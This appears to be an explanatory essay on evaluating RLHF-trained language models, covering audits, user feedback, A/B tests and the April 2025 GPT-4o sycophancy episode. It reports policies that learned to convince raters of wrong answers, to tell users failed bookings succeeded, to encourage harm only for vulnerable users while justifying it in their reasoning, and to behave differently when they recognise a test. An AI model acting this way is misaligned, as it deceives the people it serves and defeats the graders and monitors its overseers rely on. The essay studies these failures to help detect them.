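In a reply published with the re-analysis, the original researchers defended the setup, saying it deliberately simulated weak supervision. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid it, even if the leading laboratories can.

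The first argument has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, and most people would read perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. But a rater who doubts a quotation can search the passage for it. The reward model had no passage to search, so an invented quotation could earn as much reward as a real one. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy. No developer who wanted correct answers would do that on purpose, and a policy that can't find the answer can earn little reward except by sounding convincing.

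The QuALITY figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. The human measurements still stand, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and their criticism concerns how the policies were trained. Raters who had the passage and didn't know which policy they were judging accepted far more wrong answers from the trained one, and the approval figures alone would have looked like progress. A faulty reward produced this result without any instruction to deceive, and a developer could introduce the same fault by accident.

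The programming result is more reliable. The reward came from running the program, so no missing story could distort it, and a correct program always earned full reward. The experiment's code did have two flaws. It cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions, and it limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't retrain the policy to check. The result probably shows what happens when a reward checks only what a hurried rater would check.

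The rerun measured correctness but not approval, so approval could have risen even faster than correctness. A policy with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and without a human study no one knows whether training made those wrong answers more convincing.

Evidence from *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also points in the same direction as the original claim. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase over the starting model. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words became about 9.8% more frequent, and misleading but literally true statements about 4.1% more frequent. However, the last two figures measure misleading language, and an answer full of weasel words can still be correct.

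Chandna and colleagues accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products, because of user feedback rather than the judgements of paid raters.

### How many outputs the audit needs

The false positive rates above come from fairly small samples. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions so that the two policies were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. That left about 100 shared errors for the comparison. (The other 50 were questions that only one policy got right, and the researchers reweighted the results to reflect how common each kind was.)

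If each verdict is independent, the 95% margin of error on a rise from 41% to 65% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{100} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 points. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 37 points. For programming, where the rate rose by 18 points, the range is about 5 to 32. Both rises are probably real, but their sizes are very uncertain.

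The evidence that approval rose is much weaker than the evidence that the false positive rate did. With 250 outputs per policy and an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between policies is about 9 points, so the 6.0-point rise in approval in the first setting could be chance.

Verdicts aren't fully independent. Both policies answered the same questions, which tends to narrow the margin of error, but each rater judged many outputs, which tends to widen it. When Wen and colleagues treated each rater as a single observation and tested whether error rates had risen, the p-value was 0.003 in both QuALITY settings. For programming, which had only ten raters, it was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to use more raters and have each judge fewer outputs.

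Detecting smaller effects requires many more outputs. To bring the margin down to 5 points at rates near 45%, a developer would need about 760 wrong outputs per policy. At ten minutes each, judging the outputs from two policies would take about 250 hours, compared with 150 for the entire original study. An 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point rise would require roughly twice as many wrong outputs. Raters must also see plenty of correct outputs, or they will learn to reject everything.

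Wrong outputs get rarer as the policy improves. If it is right 90% of the time, finding 760 errors takes about 7,600 questions with established answers, and more if both policies have to be wrong on the same question. An answer key or program tests make this affordable, because the developer can find the errors automatically and pay raters to judge only some of the outputs. When experts must establish each answer by hand, most developers will be able to detect only large changes.

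### Why the check must stay out of the reward

If a developer found that raters accept too many wrong answers and responded by adding the audit to the reward, for example by penalising every output the audit marks as wrong, the audit would lose its value as a check.

Suppose a policy makes 100 errors, and the experts who establish the correct answers catch 60 of them in an audit, since even experts with no time limit miss things. If the developer penalises those 60, the policy can learn to answer the 60 questions correctly, which leaves 40 errors. It can also learn to replace the 60 errors with ones the experts miss, which leaves 100. In both cases the audit now finds no errors. Once the developer has trained on the audit, a fall in the number of errors caught is therefore no longer evidence that the policy has improved, only that it has become good at passing the audit.

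An exact answer key is less vulnerable, since persuasive writing can't change it. But if the developer trains on the audit's questions, the policy can memorise the answers, and its score will no longer indicate how well it does on other questions.

Some developers apply the same principle to a model's written reasoning, which they monitor for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One of them, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning. If they could, training might teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI has sometimes missed this aim. Its own analysis, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, examines training runs in which graders saw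 the reasoning by mistake. The company was not very worried by those incidents, but it expects that enough training pressure on a model's reasoning would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before release.

A developer can also optimise against the audit without adding it to the reward, for example by training ten versions of a policy and releasing the one with the best audit result. Comparing many checkpoints optimises against the gold labels in the same way.

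The developer should still use a failed audit to find the cause, such as a reward model that never saw the story or raters with too little time, and fix it before retraining. The next audit then needs new questions, so the developer can write several sets at the start, give them to someone outside the training team, and open a new set for each audit.

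## Using feedback from users and deciding whether to release

Paid raters can judge only as many outputs as the developer can afford, but users of a released product give feedback for free when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two answers. A developer can use this feedback in the reward and also to decide whether to release a new model. Doing both is risky, because a model that has learned to exploit users' reactions will also do well on a test that measures those reactions.

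### How user feedback differs from annotator feedback

Unlike an annotator, who usually judges answers to strangers' questions, a user judges advice about their own marriage, essay or business plan. The user knows things that no annotator could, such as whether the advice fits their situation, but also has a stake in the verdict. In a study published in *Science*, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred such models, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The researchers concluded that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement," as quoted in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

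Users also tend to rate an answer before they know how well it worked. And because rating is optional, a small group that rates often can supply a large share of the feedback. Suppose 2% of users love being agreed with and rate one answer in ten, while everyone else rates one in a hundred. The 2% then supply 17% of all ratings.

The biggest difference between user feedback and annotator feedback is how much information the policy has about the person judging it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a policy generally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn habits that please annotators on average. But a user's messages and any stored memory of earlier conversations reveal a good deal about that user. Training on user feedback can therefore teach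 a policy to recognise people who are easily pleased and treat them differently.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether this would happen, using language models to play the users. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the policy held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. They used a variant of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual ratings instead of the paired comparisons that ordinary RLHF needs. They trained the policy until the ratings levelled off.

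There were four settings, with 128,000 opening situations between them:

- In therapy-style conversations, the user wanted approval for something harmful, such as drug use or theft.
- In booking conversations, the policy tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
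- In political conversations, the user's question revealed an opinion.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the policy learned harmful habits, which became more extreme as training went on. The policy encouraged drug use and theft, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had never tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted for raters who see only part of the work.

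In the therapy setting, the researchers then gave each user a short background. A small minority appeared gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded encouragement. The rest appeared independent and rewarded good advice. Even when the vulnerable group was 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

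The idealised formula for RLHF helps explain why being rare protects these users so little. It treats each prompt separately, so the share of users who send such prompts doesn't appear in it. A real policy has to learn the difference between the two groups from limited examples, but 2% of a large product's conversations is a lot of examples. Treating the groups differently also gets more reward than any single style of answer could, because it pleases both.

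### What the safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through the sycophancy tests of Sharma and colleagues and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often hardly changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harm. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the scores matched the original model's. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on them would have found nothing wrong.

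Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But they improved the test scores, which would have given the developer more confidence in a model that was still harmful.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Vetoing often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, vetoing stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings. The policy instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a question that is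 hard to call harmful on its own.

The veto model detected open encouragement of drug use or extremism much more reliably than subtle steering. Even when the veto model removed most of the harmful conversations, the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

A monitor reading the policy's reasoning for admissions of bad intent would rarely have found any. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to a vulnerable user, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for that user.

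### How far simulated users can be trusted

The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what pleased each simulated user, so their experiments show what a policy can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are. The simulated users' backgrounds may also have made vulnerable people easier to recognise than they are in real conversations. In most settings, the same small model played both policy and user, and a policy may be better at predicting the reactions of a copy of itself.

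Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action went on to have a good experience. The conversations in the study lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on longer ones was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to a weak training method. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the main result doesn't depend on one model.

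They did not test real users because doing so would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The *Science* study partly fills this gap. Its 2,405 participants preferred sycophantic models, which suggests that the tendency to reward validation extends well beyond a few gullible people. The study did not train a model on their reactions, so whether a policy could learn to identify the most susceptible people in real traffic remains untested.

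### Why an A/B test can count harm as an improvement

Before a full release, developers often run an A/B test. They give the new model to a random group of users and compare that group's ratings and usage with those of people who still have the old one. Suppose half of all ratings are positive under the old model. The new model raises approval from 50% to 100% among the vulnerable 2% and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall approval is then

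$$0.98 \times 50\% + 0.02 \times 100\% = 51\%$$

The test shows an improvement of one percentage point, which is about two standard errors with 20,000 independent ratings for each model. More ratings would only make the developer more confident that the new model is better. If the 2% of users give ratings as often as in the earlier example, and so supply 17% of the total, measured approval rises by more than eight points.

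The people being harmed give the highest ratings, so breaking the results down by type of user doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to examine what the model wrote to these users. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include about 20 to the vulnerable group, and if one in ten of those concerned a harmful wish, only about two would show the behaviour.

An A/B test is still useful for finding problems that annoy people, such as slow or broken answers. A fall in approval is a good reason to delay a release, but a rise is weaker evidence for going ahead, particularly if the developer trained the model on the same kind of feedback.

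### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of evidence when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

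OpenAI reports that the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and that it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

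Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its own favourable measurements. It released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believes they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI doesn't describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed.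 Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A small calculation shows why the proposed explanation is plausible. Suppose the original reward has a tilt of −0.40, meaning that answers correcting a false belief score higher than answers endorsing it. Three changes each raise the tilt by 0.15. One change alone leaves it at −0.25, which still favours correcting the belief, but all three together bring it to +0.05, so training rewards agreement. Testing each change separately would miss this, so a developer needs to measure the tilt again with all the changes combined.

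By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

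Its first statement also included plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer more personalisation. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but a person may stay satisfied for months with advice that harms them. Personalisation gives users more control, but it could also give the policy more of the information it needs to target them.

### What developers have reported since

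OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model that August, includes sycophancy scores, where lower is better. On conversations resembling real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and two versions of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and 0.040. In early A/B tests of the version that scored 0.052, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less prevalent among paying users.

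These A/B tests were more informative than the one in April because they measured what the model wrote in a random sample of responses, instead of whether users liked it. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it does not say in the card whether the training and the tests used different graders. If they used the same one, both results could overstate the improvement, as with any detector that a developer trains against.

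The August tests also left gaps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI ran them on the model it had already released and on an updated version.

| Share of responses without disallowed content | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
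| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures are a poor measure of ordinary use, and the comparison favours any newer model. Even so, OpenAI released the August model before it had these tests.

By 2026, OpenAI had begun replaying real conversations to predict how a new model would behave. The method removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and uses a grader to count the bad responses. After release, the developer can repeat the count on real traffic to check the prediction. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases.

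In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts chosen from past failures, did so in 7. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Replayed conversations are therefore more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

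The method isn't yet accurate enough to be the only basis for a release decision. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted that disallowed emotional reliance would fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate rose to 32.1. This error is important because OpenAI had named over-reliance as one of the risks of the GPT-4o update. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

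Replaying also tests only one response at a time, so it could miss a model that becomes more flattering over a long conversation. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely. This is a firmer commitment than the company had in April 2025. But the card's safety overview focuses on dangers such as cyberattacks, evading monitoring and exceeding authorised limits, and none of its seven points concerns sycophancy. The card does report better results on emotional reliance for users under 18.

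Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of users' conversations with Claude about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The company singled out these subjects as exceptions. Developers should report sycophancy by subject, since an average over all conversations would hide both figures. Anthropic's figures come from use after release, so they don't show what it tests beforehand.

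### Choosing evidence for a release decision

A developer should start by asking what each piece of evidence has in common with the training signal.

| Evidence | What it may share with the training signal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and usage in an A/B test | Users' preferences, if the reward includes their feedback | Harm that users enjoy |
| Test prompts scored by the reward's own grader | The grader's mistakes | Any flattery that the grader overlooks |
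| New prompts scored by a separate grader | Little, if the developer has never trained on them | Behaviour that depends on who the user is |
| Replayed conversations from real users | The grader, unless the developer keeps a separate one | Rare failures and those that build up over several turns |
| Experts trying the model | Little, if they did not supply the training judgements | Rare failures |

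Several favourable results count for less if they all depend on the same users or the same grader.

The tests should include questions without a factual answer, because much flattery concerns a person's conduct. The *Science* study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The 11 models it tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, took the poster's side 51% of the time on average. A developer could run the same test with new posts, though a forum's verdict is only a rough guide to what is right.

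A developer can test for targeting by sending the model the same request from different people. Williams and colleagues showed their trained model two situations that differed only in the user's character, and the model encouraged one user while giving the other sound advice. A developer can build many such pairs, varying the person's apparent dependence, beliefs or stored memories. Any consistent difference in how readily the model endorses a harmful plan needs an explanation.

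These pairs also save a lot of work. If a developer finds no failures in 300 independent conversations with vulnerable users, the failure rate for that group is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. If the group makes up 2% of users, a developer would need to sample about 15,000 conversations at random to get 300 with that group.

### What should block a release

The developer should write down the criteria for blocking a release before seeing any results. Otherwise, a good A/B test result creates pressure to explain away a bad result elsewhere. For sycophancy, the developer could reasonably require that the new model not endorse false beliefs or harmful plans more often than the old one, overall or on any sensitive subject, and not treat vulnerable users worse. If the tests are too small to rule out a serious increase, the developer should collect more data before releasing the model.

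Experts' impressions are harder to turn into a rule. Letting any tester's unease block a release indefinitely would give personal taste too much influence, but ignoring unease altogether would repeat the mistake of April 2025. A workable compromise is to let a tester's concern pause the release until someone has measured the suspected problem. For instance, the testers could compare 50 pairs of answers from the old and new models without knowing which model wrote which. If they found the new model more flattering in 35 pairs, the result would be nearly three standard errors from an even split, giving the developer a measured reason to stop.

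Such pauses need not cause long delays. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so delaying each by a week would have added five weeks in total. If a concern cannot be measured in the time available, a named person should decide and record the reasons.

### What to watch after release

A gradual release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The developer should leave some users on the old model for a few weeks and grade random responses from both. Comparing the new model only with last month's figures can mislead, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

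The sample size determines which problems the developer can detect. In 100,000 responses, the predicted rate of emotional reliance would produce about 11 cases and the actual rate about 32, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. In 10,000 responses, the counts would be about one and three, which is too small a difference to draw a conclusion from.

Approval ratings remain a poor way to detect flattery after release. The developer can learn more by asking some users weeks later how the advice turned out. People who followed bad advice may still defend it, so the questions should be about events, such as whether they made up with a friend or lost money.

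The developer should also decide in advance which results will trigger a return to the old model, and keep that model ready to run. OpenAI found that changing the system prompt is quicker, but says it has a more limited effect than changing the training.

Outside auditors can also check some of this without relying on the developer's choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and graded the new models' responses. The average prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. These predictions are too imprecise to set a limit on rare failures, but 64% of the time the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better.
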